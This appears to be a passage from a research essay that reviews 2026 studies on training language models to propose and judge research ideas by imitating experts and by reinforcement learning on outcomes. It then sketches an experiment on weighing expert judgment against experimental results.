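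Kale and colleagues built a generator in a similar way. They trained it to imitate about 35,000 published ideas, then used reinforcement learning with β = 0.01 and a reward from a model that predicts citations. Three language models compared each generated idea with the published idea for the same goal. By majority vote, 31% of the original model's ideas counted as impactful, 27% after imitation, and 52% after reinforcement learning. Imitation may have failed to help because the published ideas came in roughly equal numbers from five citation levels, so the model learned to write typical ideas rather than good ones. All three voting models preferred the final generator, but the size of the gain is uncertain because their acceptance rates for the same ideas ranged from 20% to 82%.

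Experimental results are a more direct outcome than citations. In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) turned 1,000 papers into tasks on which AI systems can try to beat the original method. They trained a small model to imitate 1,000 examples of other AI systems' research, then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) using 1,500 ideas that already had experimental scores. A stronger model then carried out the small model's ideas on ten new papers. On a scale where 0 matches the original method and 100 is the average size of the differences from it that leading models achieved, the median idea scored 41 before training, 84 after imitation and 106 after reinforcement learning. Experimental scores are the right kind of outcome for evaluating research judgment, but the prior here came from AI systems instead of human experts, and ten papers are too few for a precise estimate.

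Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, have the opposite combination, a human prior without a reward based on outcomes. They extracted 13,271 decisions by human researchers from the code histories of 599 projects, trained a model to imitate them, and used it as the reference for reinforcement learning. But the reward measured similarity to what the researchers did next, so this stage was further imitation. The data also record whether researchers kept, replaced or abandoned each decision. This could serve as weak outcome evidence, but it would not be independent of the experts, since the same people made the decisions and judged whether to keep them.

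Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, reverse the roles of experts and outcomes. Their prior uses evidence that emerged after research was proposed, and they update it with 15 choices from each of seven quantum researchers to predict that researcher's other choices. Changing only the prior raised the score from 0.58 to 0.69, and a prior based on the judge from Tong and colleagues scored 0.64. With a smaller model, updating on more choices raised the score from 0.54 with none to 0.61 with 15, though not steadily. However, the test measures agreement with each researcher, whose preferred idea may not be the one that works.

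### The missing experiment

An experiment on weighing expert judgment against outcomes would need a model that imitates experts, different numbers of outcomes for the same choice, and different values of β. Experts could first choose between pairs of untested ideas for the same goal, and a model would learn to imitate their choices. The researchers would then check, on choices left out of training, that the model's probabilities match how often experts pick each idea.

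For another 1,000 pairs, a coding model would carry out each idea 32 times, varying the datasets and the implementation. Sixteen of each idea's results would be available as evidence, and the other 16 would determine which idea was better. That makes 64,000 runs, about a quarter of the 239,506 computing jobs that Lu and colleagues needed to build their tasks, though many of those jobs were probably quick checks.

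With only two options, the researchers could calculate the target distribution exactly for every β and every number of results, so they could find out which targets predict well before training a model. The table shows what to expect if each result is a comparison that favors the worse idea 25% of the time, the errors are independent, and the experts' judgment is weighted correctly.

| Results per pair | Results alone | With experts who are right 60% of the time | With experts who are right 75% of the time |
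|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 79% | 84% |
| 4 | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| 16 | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Experts would help most when there are few results, and would add almost nothing by 16 results. If they are right only 60% of the time, they add about four points with two results, which a test on 100 pairs could easily miss. The experiment should therefore include some choices that experts consider predictable, where their judgment is likely to be more useful.

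The table counts correct picks, which can't show whether β is too small. If we leave the experts out, an idea favored by two results is better 90% of the time. At β = 0.03, the average reward from those two results would add 33 nats to its log odds. The prediction would be almost certain, and in the 10% of cases where it was wrong, it would lose about 33 nats on the log score. That averages 3.3 nats per pair, compared with 0.33 for a prediction of 90%. If the results are independent and wrong a quarter of the time, the best β should be about 0.46 with two results, 0.23 with four and 0.06 with 16. A slower decline would suggest that the results share errors or that the noise model is wrong.

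Only then would the researchers train models, using a penalty with the correct gradient and omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The runs would start from either the expert model or a general model, and would vary β and the number of results. Some should use a large β, because reinforcement learning can make a good starting policy worse. On a task in *Where to Look* (2026) that involves navigating to a target viewpoint, a model that had first learned from examples succeeded 24.8% of the time. GRPO lowered this to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and 9.4% at β = 0.01.

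The comparison should also include models trained directly on the outcome labels, without reinforcement learning. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), models trained this way on publication outcomes scored 55% to 59% on management research, while a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored 40%. If direct training also scored higher here, a poor result from reinforcement learning would be weak evidence about the value of the experts' prior.

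The final test would use pairs of ideas from a later period, with no results available to the models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* and *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* already contain thousands of pairs with benchmark results, which could extend the training data. But those pairs would need expert choices made before the results were known, and experts asked now might remember which idea won.
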